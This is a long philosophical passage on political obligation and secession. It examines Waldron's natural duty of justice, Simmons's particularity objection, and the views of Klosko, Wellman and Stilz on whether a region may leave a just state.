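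Even so, these cases support only the duty not to undermine just institutions. Someone could agree that nobody may bribe a judge in Wellington and still deny that people born in Wellington have to obey him. Waldron accepts that defenders of consent and fair play can add the outsiders' duty to their theories without contradiction. Seceders would fulfill that duty if they let the old state's courts work without interference on the other side of the new border. They reject only the courts' supervision of themselves, and the *Rainbow Warrior* case is no evidence about whether they may.

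### Two just governments in one town

So far the account describes a role that some institution should fill. Simmons asked why any actual organisation gets to fill it. Waldron answers that the organisation must be just, effective and legitimate.

He discusses only institutions that are just, because Rawls's critics have claimed that the natural duty would not bind people even to perfectly just ones. The argument against leaving also assumes a just institution. In ordinary politics, a seceder can often reply that her state is not just enough to have a claim on her, but premise B rules out that reply.

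Under the condition of effectiveness, nobody owes support to a government in exile or a hopeless insurgency merely because it would rule justly if it could. The condition may look circular, since an organisation is effective only if people comply with it, and on this view they need to comply only if it is effective. Waldron replies that each person needs only the assurance that enough others will comply. When most people first think about the matter, they find that those around them already do.

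Legitimacy is meant for cases where two organisations both claim to do justice in the same place. Waldron, writing in 1993, had in mind the Catholic enclaves of Northern Ireland, where the IRA punished muggers, collected money and handed out welfare alongside the British state. He asks what would follow if two such rivals were both just, without suggesting that these two were. A resident could not simply support both. One might tax spending and the other earnings, and each tax might be fair within its own system, but a shopkeeper who paid both would pay twice.

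There should be only one organisation in each territory, for several reasons. Rival organisations would be likely to fight, and in a more organised way than individuals do. People are also more willing to do their part when they know that others are doing theirs, and too many competing schemes would destroy that assurance. Some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, need a single answer even though it doesn't matter which. And people can't judge whether a tax is fair until they know how it fits with the property law, the schools and the welfare payments, so they need to be able to identify a single system that all of these belong to. Waldron calls an organisation legitimate if there is good reason to recognise it, rather than a rival, as the one to do justice in that territory.

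Since people mainly need to settle on the same organisation, anything that makes one stand out gives them a reason to choose it. Usually a single state is already dominant and unchallenged, and Waldron thinks this is enough. If there are two serious contenders, people may have reason to choose the stronger or the more popular. Even without a vote, one organisation is the obvious choice if most people in the territory would prefer it to the other and almost everyone knows this.

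This looks like government by consent after all, but Waldron gives consent a different job. In a consent theory, consent works like a promise, and a promise that someone would have made, but didn't, creates no obligation. Here it works like a permission or a nomination. A surgeon with an unconscious accident victim may go by her best sense of what he would have agreed to. A majority cannot make promises on behalf of a minority either, but it can show which institution most people are prepared to support. Everyone already has the duty to support whatever institution properly does justice in the territory, and the majority's preference only identifies it. It does so for foreigners too, since French officials can tell from New Zealanders' support which courts they must leave alone. (Popular support may also matter because a just institution has to be democratic, but that is a separate point.)

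It follows that an organisation that is just and strong enough to have no rivals can acquire a claim on people who never wanted it. Even a conqueror might qualify. Waldron knows that readers will resist the idea that an organisation can simply impose itself on them morally. He answers that a defender of natural duty must at some point "simply insist that the answer is yes", because this distinguishes the theory from competing theories.

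### Does the Institute get its dues?

Waldron can still agree with Simmons that nobody has to pay the philosophers' Institute in Montana. He says that an institution can be just in two senses. It can charge people and distribute benefits fairly, and it can do something that justice requires. The Institute is just in the first sense, but justice does not require people to provide philosophers with extra jobs and benefits. A philosopher can therefore admit that the Institute is fair, and even that helping philosophers is nice, and still refuse to pay.

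To test this, Waldron changes what the Institute does. Suppose that justice, not charity, entitles homeless people to much more than the state gives them, and the people in Montana set up an effective institute to provide it. No other organisation in the country deals justly with the problem. Then, he says, maybe everyone who knew of the institute would have to send a cheque for whatever amount it set. He grants that this sounds counterintuitive, but wonders how much of the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

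This answer rests on a disagreement with Rawls about what sort of demand justice is. Rawls compares just institutions with true theories. He says people must reform or abolish unjust institutions, just as they must reject untrue theories. Waldron thinks the comparison is misleading. Someone who offers no theory does nothing against truth, but people who live side by side and set up no courts fail in their duty of justice. They need institutions, so they may not treat supporting them as a favour.

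This settles the case of the letter from Montana, but the Gary case is harder. If the Institute there settled property disputes, protected people from violence and looked after the poor, it would be doing what justice requires, and it would have no rivals. By Waldron's tests, the children born on the reservation would owe it obedience. Simmons denies this because they have done nothing to acquire such a duty. That can't be a sufficient reason, since he himself accepts natural duties, which people have without doing anything to acquire them. He could better reply that a duty to help the injured does not normally include a duty to take orders from whichever rescuer arrives first. Waldron's answer is that justice is different because rescuers can often work separately, whereas two courts can't both make the final decision about who may use a stream.

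That is a good answer for people who share the stream, because it explains why somebody must have authority over both of them. A duty merely to help just institutions "wherever they may be" would not give anyone that authority. So Simmons seems to be wrong that the natural duty never includes compliance. But the answer does not settle how far from the stream the court's authority extends.

### Who counts as a neighbour?

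Simmons later focused on this weakness. Luo (2018), in *Political obligation as a moral necessity*, quotes him asking whether people are neighbours if they live ten miles apart, or fifty, or on opposite sides of a mountain. Simmons adds that who threatens whom "depends on far more than simple physical proximity". Luo illustrates the worry with Yanbian, on China's border with North Korea. Many Chinese citizens there are ethnic Koreans who speak Korean and do business with North Koreans, and they live thousands of miles from their fellow citizens in Hainan. If nearness decided their obligations, they would seem to owe more to North Koreans than to people in Hainan.

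Proximity is also a matter of degree, so *Putting proximity in its place* (2020) denies that it can divide the world into peoples or territories. If each village along a road is close to the next, there is no point on the road where the neighbours stop. In *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, Miller describes a world where Kant's test would work, made up of small inhabited islands separated by wide stretches of sea. On most of the actual Earth, people live and trade without natural breaks, and where there is a break, a border probably caused it. Miller allows that a state could be too small to contain most of its people's property disputes, or too big for its laws to be effective. Between those limits many maps are possible, and the duty to live under common law does not favour any of them.

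This leads to a charge of circularity. Pomona College's *Obey the Just States?*, a set of course notes on Waldron's paper, gives the example of "one person, one vote", a principle that the state itself limited to citizens. So the state, like the Institute, makes a rule for certain people, announces that it will administer the rule, and tells them to comply because the rule is for them.

Luo defends proximity by giving it a legal meaning. People are born into states whose territories others settled long ago, and Luo thinks that the law, not distance, decides whom they unavoidably live with. Suppose an American fences off some land near the Mexican border and refuses to pay tax on it. She harms someone in Hawaii who pays her taxes, but not a Mexican who lives a few miles away. This account covers Yanbian, whose residents share a legal system with Hainan. It also covers travellers, since a Dutch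 visitor to the United States can be under both countries' laws at once.

Luo adds that the particularity problem concerns only the duty's application, not its justification. If I promise to meet someone at nine on Tuesday, I have to be there because people should keep their promises, and the appointment merely specifies what that general duty requires of me. Birth in a jurisdiction would likewise specify what the general duty to live under law requires.

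The comparison with a promise doesn't help much here, because people choose to make appointments but nobody chooses to be born in Yanbian. Luo could appeal to accidents instead, as the thesis does elsewhere. If I step on someone's foot by accident, I owe that person an apology, even though I didn't choose them. But legal proximity has a further problem. The taxpayer in Hawaii has a complaint because American law has authority over the land by the border, so her complaint can't be evidence that it should have that authority. Since that authority is what a secessionist disputes, legal proximity works badly in that case, though it works well for a tax evader.

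Waldron could have given a better reply by treating borders the way he treats rival governments. People need some line between jurisdictions, no line is uniquely correct, and the existing one stands out because it already exists. The French rule about driving on the right is just as arbitrary, and the French state made it, but drivers in France still have to follow it. This reply avoids a vicious circle because a state's history would explain where the line is, and the need for a line would explain why people should respect it.

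However, this reply gives less support to existing borders than it seems to. A lone driver who switches to the left causes crashes, but if a whole island switched, nobody on the mainland would be in danger. The need for an agreed rule counts heavily against individuals who break it, but much less against a region that replaces it with another workable rule.

Simmons thinks that Kant, Rawls and their followers all have trouble explaining borders for the same reason. He argues in *Democratic Authority and the Boundary Problem* (2013) that theories that base authority only on features of the state, such as the justice of its basic institutions, cannot put the boundaries between states in the natural places. Theories that consider past dealings between a state and its subjects have more to base those boundaries on. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Boundaries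 of Authority*, he thinks people need to know why a state may rule a particular population and territory at all before they ask how it should rule.

Some philosophers who are closer to Kant concede much of this. Stilz (2019), in *Territorial boundaries and history*, agrees that whether a boundary is legitimate is a different question from whether the institutions inside it are just, though she thinks Simmons makes boundaries depend far too much on the past. Huber, in *No right to unilaterally claim your territory*, examines several Kantian attempts to derive the authority of territorial states from legitimate authority in general, including the appeal to proximity, and finds that none succeeds.

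### Where the theory holds

In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons distinguishes the rights that states claim over their subjects, against foreigners and over land. Waldron's account of what insiders owe corresponds to the rights over subjects, and his ban on undermining just institutions corresponds to the rights against foreigners. He starts with a territory and asks who should do justice there, and gives no separate account of the rights over land.

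This is enough for people who stay inside a territory with undisputed borders, and premise C is true of them. It is also true of scattered households that want to live by their own rules in an ordinary just state. Their houses are not territories in Waldron's sense. Wherever the borders ran, each household would have neighbours and would be an insider to some court it shared with them.

Waldron's test of popular support doesn't settle whether a region may leave, because the test must be applied to a particular territory, and the two sides disagree about which territory that should be. Suppose a just state has ten million people, two million of whom live on the coast. On the coast, 1.4 million want a state of their own, and everyone else in the country wants to keep it together. If the test covers the whole country, 86% prefer the existing state and it is legitimate on the coast. If the test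 covers only the coast, 70% prefer a new state. Pomona College's notes reach a similar impasse over whether California could secede. The duty to comply with the existing state counts against secession, and the need for popular support counts in favour. The notes conclude, "I do not know what to say about that question."

Waldron's other test, dominance, does give a result, but the result changes with the facts. As long as the old state's police and courts are the only effective ones on the coast, the old state applies to everyone there and premise C is true. If the secession succeeds and the new government's just courts have worked for a year without a rival, the new state is dominant on the coast and people there have to support it.

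## What does the duty ask for, and how strong is it?

According to premise D, leaving withholds support. Even when it is clear which government people have to support, whether this premise is true depends on what counts as support. Philosophers have worked that out for ordinary states, so applying their answers to the coastal region is an extrapolation.

### Four things people might owe

A duty to support just institutions could require people to obey the law, contribute money or work, help create such institutions where there are none, and not undermine those that exist. Leaving affects each of these requirements differently.

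Unlike a lawful emigrant, the coast would break the law by leaving if the order's constitution said that no region may withdraw. Its leaders might reply that such a ban is unjust and that nobody has to obey it, but Rawls holds that a law's injustice is usually not enough to release people from it. He thinks people living under a just constitution must put up with some unjust laws, within limits, because no workable procedure will always decide in their favour. On his view, the coast would have some duty to obey even a mildly unjust ban.

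Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, reaches a similar result from the meaning of obedience. To obey a law is to do what it requires because it requires it, so a duty to obey can't depend on whether each law is just. It can depend on whether the whole legal system is just, and Walton suggests that a system is just enough if keeping it is more likely to promote justice than replacing it with another or with nothing. On the day of the vote, that comparison favours the order, whose courts have a record, over courts that the coast has not yet opened. If the coast could show that its own courts would be equally good, there would be a tie, and read literally, Walton's test would no longer support obedience to the order. (Walton is thinking of replacing a whole system, so the test may need changing for a region that withdraws from one.)

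The shipowner who emigrates in June still owes tax on what she earned before she left, and the coast still owes its share of the order's debts. They stop paying only future tax, which counts as withholding support only if they owed that tax whether or not they stayed. Stilz would let states tax emigrants, so on her view emigrants may owe part of it.

If the coast left and founded a just state, it would fulfil the duty to create just institutions. If it closed the order's courts and opened none of its own, it would breach that duty towards everyone living there. It could hardly plead that new courts cost too much, since it would have created the need for them by closing the old ones.

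A peaceful departure breaches Waldron's ban on undermining just institutions only if losing the region damages the order.

### Does the duty have a cost limit?

Rawls applies his limit on personal sacrifice only to the duty to create just institutions, but he isn't entirely consistent. When he discusses heroic acts, he says people are released from the duty to bring about a great good "when the cost to ourselves is considerable", and he writes as if natural duties in general had such exemptions.

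Whether the limit also applies to a duty to stay matters a lot to the people on the coast. By assumption they are not oppressed, so the burden of staying is living under a government they don't want. A limited duty would let them leave if that burden is considerable, but not otherwise.

In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (1994) argues that a weak duty, one that binds only when the burden is limited, can't support a state, because states collect heavy taxes and sometimes conscript people who may die. In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (2020) illustrates how little a weak duty demands. Someone who lets a man drown in a swimming pool to save her shoes deserves severe condemnation, but someone who won't enter a burning building that might collapse on him probably doesn't.

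Rawls needs a strong duty, one that holds however heavy the burden, but Klosko thinks a strong duty to comply can't be natural. Rawls justifies his principles by asking what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. Klosko argues that such people would accept heavy burdens only for a state that gave them indispensable benefits, such as defence or public order. But then only those who receive these benefits have the duty, and they owe it to the people who provide them, whereas natural duties hold between everyone.

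Rawls defends an unconditional duty on grounds of stability. If people were bound only once they had voluntarily accepted benefits, citizens would wonder which of their neighbours were bound, and the state might have to rely more on force. Leaving raises a similar worry, since few towns would help pay for a sea wall meant to last fifty years if the town next door might withdraw next spring. But open secession creates less doubt than secret tax evasion, because everybody knows who has left. The worry seems to support requiring long notice and settlement of debts more than a permanent ban.

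Klosko's dilemma isn't conclusive, because a duty can be both natural and strong. A passer-by owes it to one particular man to pull him out of the pool, and her duty is still natural. Klosko also concedes in a footnote to the later paper that a Kantian version would probably deal more easily with burdens on the person who has the duty, because Kant's duty is to avoid wronging people rather than to benefit them. Avoiding a heavy burden is a poor excuse for wronging someone.

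However, Kant's strong duty is to live under common law with one's neighbours, and in their own state the coast's people would still share a common law with all their neighbours except those just across the new border. A strong duty to contribute in return for benefits doesn't clearly continue once the benefits stop, and a weak duty no longer binds if staying is burdensome enough. None of these versions gives the order a strong claim to keep a region that wants to leave.

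Other reasons can outweigh even a strong duty. Rawls distinguishes what someone ought to do other things equal from what she ought to do all things considered, and he admits he does not know a general way to settle conflicts between natural duties.

### Rescue and human rights

Other philosophers have tried to define the duty's aim more exactly. Buchanan describes it as a duty to help ensure that everyone has access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains his reasoning that to respect human rights, people must not only avoid violating them but also do what they can to stop others from violating them, at least when the personal sacrifice isn't too great. Obeying a state that protects rights is one way to help stop violations.

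Klosko finds Buchanan inconsistent about how much the duty requires. Buchanan often says that it can require serious sacrifices, but his formal argument shows only that it is implausible that we have no significant duty at all, "not even a limited one".

On this version, the coast breaches the duty only if someone loses access to justice. Nobody does if the new courts open as soon as the old ones close. But if they take six months to open, two million people have no courts in the meantime, including 600,000 who voted against leaving. The coast's leaders would then have wronged those two million people, but not the billions elsewhere, whose courts never closed.

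Wellman bases his argument on rescuing others from danger. Life without a state is dangerous, only a state can remove the danger, and a state works only if most people obey it. He concludes that a state may make each person obey for the sake of the others. He denies that it may coerce someone for her own benefit, because he thinks people are entitled to decide for themselves which benefits to pursue. A better life inside the order therefore wouldn't justify making the coast stay. Danger to other people could, but in the case as described the departure endangers no one.

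Wellman measures the burden of a duty by subtracting what a person gains from what she gives up. If the drowning man will pay for his rescuer's ruined shoes, the rescuer gives up less. Likewise, a conscript gets national defence in return for her service. Klosko answers that in a large country she would get the same defence whether or not she served, so it can't offset the burden of serving. That seems right, and it leaves the duty of rescue too weak to demand much of anyone.

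### May people choose how to promote justice?

Simmons objects that Wellman's duty is closer to charity than to rescue. A man drowning in a pool needs help from whoever is there, but statelessness threatens everyone all the time, and there is no particular person to save. People who owe something to charity may choose between Doctors Without Borders and the American Heart Association. If the duty of justice works the same way, they may also choose which just institutions to help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the awkward conclusion that if a taxpayer's money would do more for human rights in a poor country, she would best do her duty by evading her taxes.

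The reply is that people can achieve justice only by coordinating, and that coordination takes away this freedom. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare used the example of typhus. If few people keep clean, one more clean person does little to stop the disease. Once a law gets nearly everyone to keep clean, one person who refuses can spoil the result. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, argues similarly that if taxes on the rich are unjustly low, justice requires rich people to campaign for a better tax law rather than hand out cash individually, since nobody can foresee how such gifts will combine with what everyone else does.

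This reply works against the tax evader, because a court can't plan its budget if each taxpayer decides every year whether a hospital abroad deserves her money more. It also works against the 40,000 scattered households, at least for the disputes they have with their neighbours. Lefkowitz (2007), in *Simmons’ Critique of Natural Duty Approaches*, also thinks Simmons's objections to Wellman are less damaging than they look, although he finds other faults in Wellman's theory.

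But the need to coordinate doesn't determine how large the group must be. Valentini holds that a state can have duties of justice if it would be likely enough to secure justice if it tried, which depends on whether its citizens would probably comply. Two million people with working courts and a tax office could meet that condition. They would be promoting justice together rather than each in a private way, so the reply to the tax evader doesn't apply to them.

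### Doing one's share when others don't

Valentini writes mainly about what people owe when institutions are unjust or missing. In a fully just state, citizens simply have to obey the law, while in a somewhat unjust one, each person must do a fair share of the work of reform.

Suppose a university cancels classes whenever a lecturer is away, because staff contracts don't provide for substitutes. If 70% of the staff campaign for better contracts and 30% do nothing, the students can complain about the 30%, but they can't demand that the others work harder unless covering for colleagues is already part of the job. The 70% may still have a duty of beneficence to do more, but that is a duty to help people with one's own resources, and nobody can claim such help as a right. If someone can foresee that hardly anyone else will contribute and that her share will achieve nothing, justice normally doesn't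 require her to contribute even that share.

Premise B makes the order just, so these rules don't loosen anyone's duty to comply with it, but they matter for the state that the coast wants to build. Suppose the coast leaves and only a tenth of its people will pay for courts, too few for the courts to open. Each of them can then say that paying would be pointless. On Valentini's account, they might end up with no courts although none of them had failed in a duty of justice by refusing to pay. That is a good reason not to leave until enough people have committed to paying.

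### Paying back what one receives

Klosko also objects that natural duty theories ignore reciprocity, the requirement to give something back for what one receives. In his example, an army protects Anne but not Ben, who lives outside the area it covers, and neither of them contributes. If the only reason to contribute were that other people need protection, Anne and Ben would be equally at fault. Klosko thinks Anne is obviously more to blame, and that seems right.

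Waldron could answer that Anne is an insider and Ben an outsider. But this explains her fellow citizens' anger in a roundabout way, since they seem to be angry that she takes something and gives nothing back. Still, Rawls allows that one person can have both a natural duty and an obligation of fairness to the same institution. Klosko's criticism therefore counts against the view that the natural duty explains everything people owe the state, and much less against the duty itself.

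Reciprocity gives little support to the argument against leaving. Klosko also gives the example of Carl, who lives in another country, gets his defence there, and so owes his contribution there. If the coast sets up its own police and schools, its people become like Carl for those services. The legal philosopher Leslie Green, whom Klosko quotes, similarly says that people who jump the subway turnstile are free-riding, but people who walk instead are not.

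Klosko replies that some benefits reach people whether they want them or not. In his example, Adam's neighbours fit catalytic converters and drive less, but Adam does neither. The air stays clean as long as most people cooperate, so Adam hurts nobody, but he is still free-riding.

A world order would probably provide several benefits of this kind. If the machine stabilised the climate or stopped epidemics, the coast would benefit even after it had left. In the earlier paper, Klosko allows that people can owe something to a foreign state on this ground. If Belgians could not live bearable lives without something France provided, they would have to help pay for it. He expects such cases to be rare, and he puts a heavy burden of proof on the state that demands payment. Under a world order they might be common, and the coast might owe a large sum every year for its climate, but it could pay while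 remaining outside the order.

### A looser tie to one's own state

Philosophers want a theory of political obligation to explain why every resident has to obey the state and why people owe this chiefly to their own state. Critics usually treat the failure to meet the second demand, known as the particularity problem, as a defect of natural duty theories. In *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, Maltais argues that none of the theories based on consent, fairness, membership or natural duty meets both demands. He thinks the second demand is at fault and should be relaxed. On his view, people have obligations to their state only if their community makes a meaningful effort to secure the essential goods of political order for needy outsiders too.

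The philosopher Massimo Renzo agrees that natural duty theories weaken the tie, but he concludes that they can't justify political obligations because they leave no room for special concern for fellow citizens. That conclusion seems too strong, since a community can make a meaningful effort for outsiders and still spend most of its money at home.

If Maltais is right, the coast would still have duties to people elsewhere after leaving the order. It would have little to do as long as the order kept everyone else safe and fed. But suppose rich people on the coast want to leave so that they can stop paying for poorer regions, and those regions then go short. A coastal state that made no effort to help them would have no claim to its own citizens' obedience. The looser tie makes it easier to change states, but it also makes it harder to use a new border as an excuse for neglecting the people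 outside it.

### Two million out of eight billion

Even if the coast paid for everything it still received, its leaving could do harm. Suppose it now pays the order six billion dollars a year more than it gets back. Spread over everyone who remains, the loss would be about 75 cents each a year. If the order instead cut the whole sum from a programme for the million poorest people, each of them would lose 6,000 dollars a year. So the order can work as before only if it spreads the loss, as a just order presumably would.

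The people who remain can't use the extra 75 cents to prove that the coast did wrong, because whether that cost is unfair depends on whether the coast had a right to leave. If it had no right, it has left them to pay its share, but if it had one, their own fair shares have gone up a little, as they would after a fall in the birth rate.

Wellman faces a related problem with individuals, since a state still protects people even if one of them disobeys. In reply, he adds a principle of fairness, which requires everyone to do a fair share of the "Samaritan chore" even when one person's share makes no difference. Klosko suggests that where a scheme needs most people but not all, a fair procedure such as a draft lottery should decide who is excused. Adam's conduct is wrong because he excuses himself without any lottery.

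Like Adam, the coast excuses itself. The world's eight billion people would make up 4,000 regions of its size, and if all of them left, the order would no longer exist. But Adam wants the clean air that his neighbours' efforts produce, while the coast is giving up most of what the order provides. And if the other regions followed, the result could be 4,000 just states rather than lawlessness, although they might manage the climate badly.

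If the order works as before and the coast pays its debts, most of the eight billion have little to complain about except that the coast broke a law against leaving. The 600,000 people on the coast who voted to stay have lost more, namely courts that they accepted and had been supporting. As long as the new courts protect them, the coast breaches neither Buchanan's duty nor Wellman's. Their complaint is that their neighbours have changed who governs them, and a duty to support just institutions doesn't settle whether neighbours may do that.

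## May people leave a just state to found another just one?

The duty of justice might require people to live under some just government, because their neighbours' rights are insecure without one, but not under the particular government they have now. Car insurance works this way in most countries. Drivers must carry it so that there is money for anyone they injure, but they can choose the company, and they do nothing wrong by switching if the new policy starts when the old one ends. If the duty of justice is similar, Premise D would be false of the coastal region, which wants to exchange one just government for another, but still true of a region that wanted no government at all.

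Governments differ from insurers in that two neighbours need the same court of last resort to settle a quarrel about the stream between them. So individuals can't change governments without moving. A whole region perhaps could, if its people quarrel mostly with one another. Stilz now holds something like this view, though she started much closer to the argument against leaving.

### How Stilz changed her mind

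Stilz's first book, *Liberal Loyalty* (2009), asks why Sally from Toronto owes taxes and obedience to Canada and not to the United States. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stilz's answer has two parts. First, she draws on Kant and Rousseau to argue that only a state can settle what people's rights are and judge disputes about them impartially, and that the state must be democratic. That explains why Sally should support a state, but not why it should be Canada. For the second part, Stilz compares citizens to players in an orchestra. Many people value music, but those who play together owe one another things they don't owe to other orchestras. Similarly, Canadians have worked out together what freedom and equality mean in their country, and this shared practice ties Sally to Canada's institutions.

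Musicians choose to join their orchestra, however, while Sally did not choose to be born in Canada. Stilz replies that if a group of strangers happen to be near a fire and could rescue people from it, none of them may refuse to help on the ground that he never chose to be in the group. The reviewer doubts that this example helps, because the particularity problem is about states that are already just enough, where there is no emergency.

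Stilz also lets Sally emigrate, which creates another difficulty. The easier it is to leave, the more people seem free to choose where to do their duty of justice, and Stilz set out to avoid theories that allow this. To guard against it, she requires people to uphold institutions together with those whose rights their actions regularly affect. But the reviewer points out that this group may not match the people inside a state's borders. A fishing port may affect the next port along the coast, beyond the proposed border, more than it affects farmers in the hills on its own side.

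In articles from about the same time, Stilz held that only states can have jurisdiction over territory. On this view, Miller argues, Canada has the right to Quebec's land because it governs Quebec, and Quebeckers could not claim the land until Canada gave it up. Miller thinks this favours existing states too much. A monarchy that falls in a revolution can't reclaim the country on the ground that it used to represent the people. By the same reasoning, a state can't keep a province merely because it once represented the people there.

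By 2015 Stilz had given up the view that only states can create a people with a claim to govern itself. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), she separates two interests people have in their government. As "takers", they want it to protect their rights. As "makers", they want to build and run it with others and to see the result as their own. She reports Einstein's remark that he thought of allegiance to a government as something like "the relationship with a life insurance company". Someone with that attitude is only a taker. A tourist in Brazil is in much the same position, since she needs some law of property while she is there but, unlike most Brazilians, doesn't mind whose it is.

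On this account, a legitimate state needs both just institutions and its people's affirmation. People affirm their state if they willingly do their part, for instance by obeying the law and paying taxes, and regard their cooperation as a joint project worth continuing. They don't have to like what the government does. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if he appointed the candidate she wanted.

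If a region's people can't affirm their state, they still have a duty of justice, but it no longer clearly ties them to that state. In *The Value of Self-Determination*, which Miller quotes, Stilz says alienated people must submit to "some reasonably just coercer", but perhaps not to their current one. She asks why they can't set up a different institution, provided that it leaves other people just as free and fits the region's values better.

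*Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) turns this into a general theory of states, which Stilz summarised in an interview with Morales-Gálvez, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (2021). A state may rule a territory if the people there have a right to live there, if it secures basic justice, and if it represents their shared will to be governed together. Stilz rejects the functionalist theory that securing justice in a territory is enough to justify ruling it, partly because a just state could then annex its neighbours.

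### What a minority has to show

Stilz gives three conditions for a minority's claim to govern itself. Its members must have been unable, for a significant period, to affirm their part in the existing state. They must have their own representative practices, tied to a territory, that they can affirm more willingly, such as a provincial government, a separatist party or a liberation movement. They must also have the political capacity to build minimally just institutions from those practices. They need not share a language or culture, or have suffered an injustice. If they meet the conditions, the state has a weighty reason to let them govern themselves, though other reasons can defeat it.

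The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Stilz distinguishes alienation caused by past oppression from alienation without such a history. She compares people in the first group to the wife of a former alcoholic, who may still reasonably want to end the marriage even if he is now sober and loving. Stilz thinks the Irish were in this position in the early twentieth century, even though Britain was governing them better than before. She compares people in the second group to a man who has lost all attachment to a family that always treated him well. He still has to pay child support, but it is often better to let him go. Her examples are Scotland and Quebec, where many people are repeatedly outvoted on how to organise political life. Their claim is weaker, so the state may impose heavier burdens on their exit or look for something short of independence.

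At best the coast is in the weaker position, and it may not qualify at all. Its people would rather govern themselves, but that doesn't mean they are lastingly unable to affirm the order, and one referendum doesn't settle whether they are. Stilz looks for majorities that persist over a series of votes with high turnout. In the interview she adds that a region should present a very clear plan for its institutions, and win either a supermajority or repeated majorities, before negotiations over secession begin.

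To test the third condition, she suggests granting independence in stages. A region would first get some local powers, then more if it used them well, with an outside authority ready to step in. Granting powers in stages would also address the danger that a region closes its old courts before the new ones open, because the new courts would already be hearing cases.

Scattered dissenters fail the second condition. As Stilz told Morales-Gálvez, a state can't deliver property law, policing, zoning or transport policy "house-by-house or neighborhood-by-neighborhood". Socialists who live all over a capitalist country may be as alienated as the Scots, but they have no area where they could run just institutions of their own. Other people's rights depend on some such institutions, so the state may require the socialists to cooperate with the existing ones. Stilz gives no weight to anarchists' refusal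 to take part in any feasible state, because it conflicts with their duty of justice to everyone else.

A group can meet all three conditions and still have to wait. If independence would probably lead to civil war, ethnic conflict or human rights abuses, Stilz thinks the state may refuse it. The group keeps its claim, and the state may have to redraw the boundaries later, when that is safer. The danger is often real. Maguire (2022) notes in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession* that around half of all civil wars involve secessionism. But if any risk of war counted, a state could defeat every claim by threatening to fight. It would be fairer to count only dangers that the state can't remove by letting the region go. A just order would presumably not attack the coast for leaving, so it would have to point to another danger, such as likely fighting between the coast's own two camps.

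Even where there is no such danger, Stilz usually prefers autonomy within the state to secession, for the sake of those who would lose a vote on independence. If a bare majority in a region wants independence and a large minority wants to stay, a federal arrangement gives each side part of what it wants. The larger state still governs the region in some matters, and the region decides the ones it cares about most.

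She makes an exception for cases where nearly everyone in the region wants to leave, there is no real prospect of war, and both states would be viable afterwards. The region then often has a moral right to secede, even if it has suffered no injustice, and the state must negotiate the separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places her close to the remedial theorists on secession, on the ground that a minority needs an injustice to outweigh the interest in stability. That description fits most of the cases she discusses, but not the exception. She wants international law to recognise a qualified right to internal autonomy, with penalties for states that persistently refuse it, but not a right to secede unilaterally.

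### Has Stilz become a consent theorist?

Miller thinks Stilz's later view leads to voluntarism, the view that political authority depends on the choice of those subject to it. Kant held that people may force their neighbours into a common state. If people may instead choose which just authority to obey, any group living together in one area could declare a new state because it preferred one, even if it was neither a colonised people nor a minority nation. Miller expects this to cause political fragmentation.

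Stilz tries to distinguish her view from consent theories by pointing out that she doesn't let disaffected individuals opt out. Miller answers that consent theorists don't either. The philosopher Harry Beran, for example, requires secessionists to be territorially concentrated and numerous enough to take on the basic responsibilities of a state. So Stilz has distinguished her view only from an extreme version of consent theory that nobody holds, except perhaps anarchists who want to discredit the state.

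Blake (2021), in *Unwanted Compatriots*, also reads Stilz as requiring actual consent, and he thinks she weighs it inconsistently. She treats a region's unwillingness to share a state with the rest of the country as a strong reason against the state's authority over it, but gives almost no weight to citizens' unwillingness to share their state with immigrants. Stilz (2021), in *Reply to My Critics*, says that she counts the actual wills only of those she calls "cooperators", because they have claims against alien rule. Immigrants rarely threaten to impose such rule. If this reply works, the coast would have to object to how and by whom it is governed, and could not leave merely to get away from newcomers it disliked.

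On the broader charge, Stilz told Morales-Gálvez, "I do not believe people are free to choose to live without government". In her view, they owe it to others to accept some minimally just government and can choose only which one.

That differs from consent theory, though the difference may be small in practice. Suppose all two million people on the coast agreed to have no courts. If authority came only from consent, nobody could object, since none of them would have consented to anything. Stilz can object, because each of them owes the others a way to settle disputes. Beran's requirements would probably rule out the plan too, but it is hard to see how consent alone could justify those requirements, whereas Stilz can derive hers from the duty of justice. She also requires lasting alienation, which Beran's requirements, as Miller reports them, don't include.

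Miller seems to be right that Stilz has departed from Kant. She says she takes from Hegel the idea that citizens should experience their state as their own. But this does little to rescue the argument against leaving. By Miller's own account, Kant's duty to live under common law doesn't favour one set of state borders over another, so it can't by itself forbid the coast to regroup. Kant's objection to taking the land is a separate matter, and Maguire argues that it can be met. He concludes that even the most plausible theory that gives territorial rights to states can't rule out unilateral secession.

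Miller would draw the boundaries by nationality. People who share a language, a history and a way of life tend to trust one another, and he thinks democracy needs this trust. Maguire, who also defends a nationalist theory, argues that nations have a presumptive claim to secede even from a legitimate state. He denies this claim to religious groups because a religious identity is too narrow for a state whose people don't all share it. If Miller or Maguire is right, the coast's case depends on whether its people are a nation. Many regions would then find it harder to leave, but some nations could still leave just states, so this would not support a general ban.

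### Is it enough to be able to run a state?

Wellman thinks capacity matters much more than alienation. He allows a regional majority to secede if the new state and the remaining one would both function. He starts from the functionalist premise that a state may coerce people only because they need it to protect their rights, and only as far as they need it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, he compares the state to a parent. Parents may decide a great deal for a child of five and less for one of sixteen, but they have no such authority over an adult, however well they brought her up. Once a region can do justice for itself, and the rest of the country can manage without it, the larger state no longer needs to rule there.

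Functionalists usually defend a state's authority by appealing to its justice, and Wellman uses the same premise to limit that authority. He also thinks that refusing to let a capable group leave is an insult. Miller quotes Wellman's description of the attitude behind colonial rule: "You cannot govern yourselves properly, and so we must govern you".

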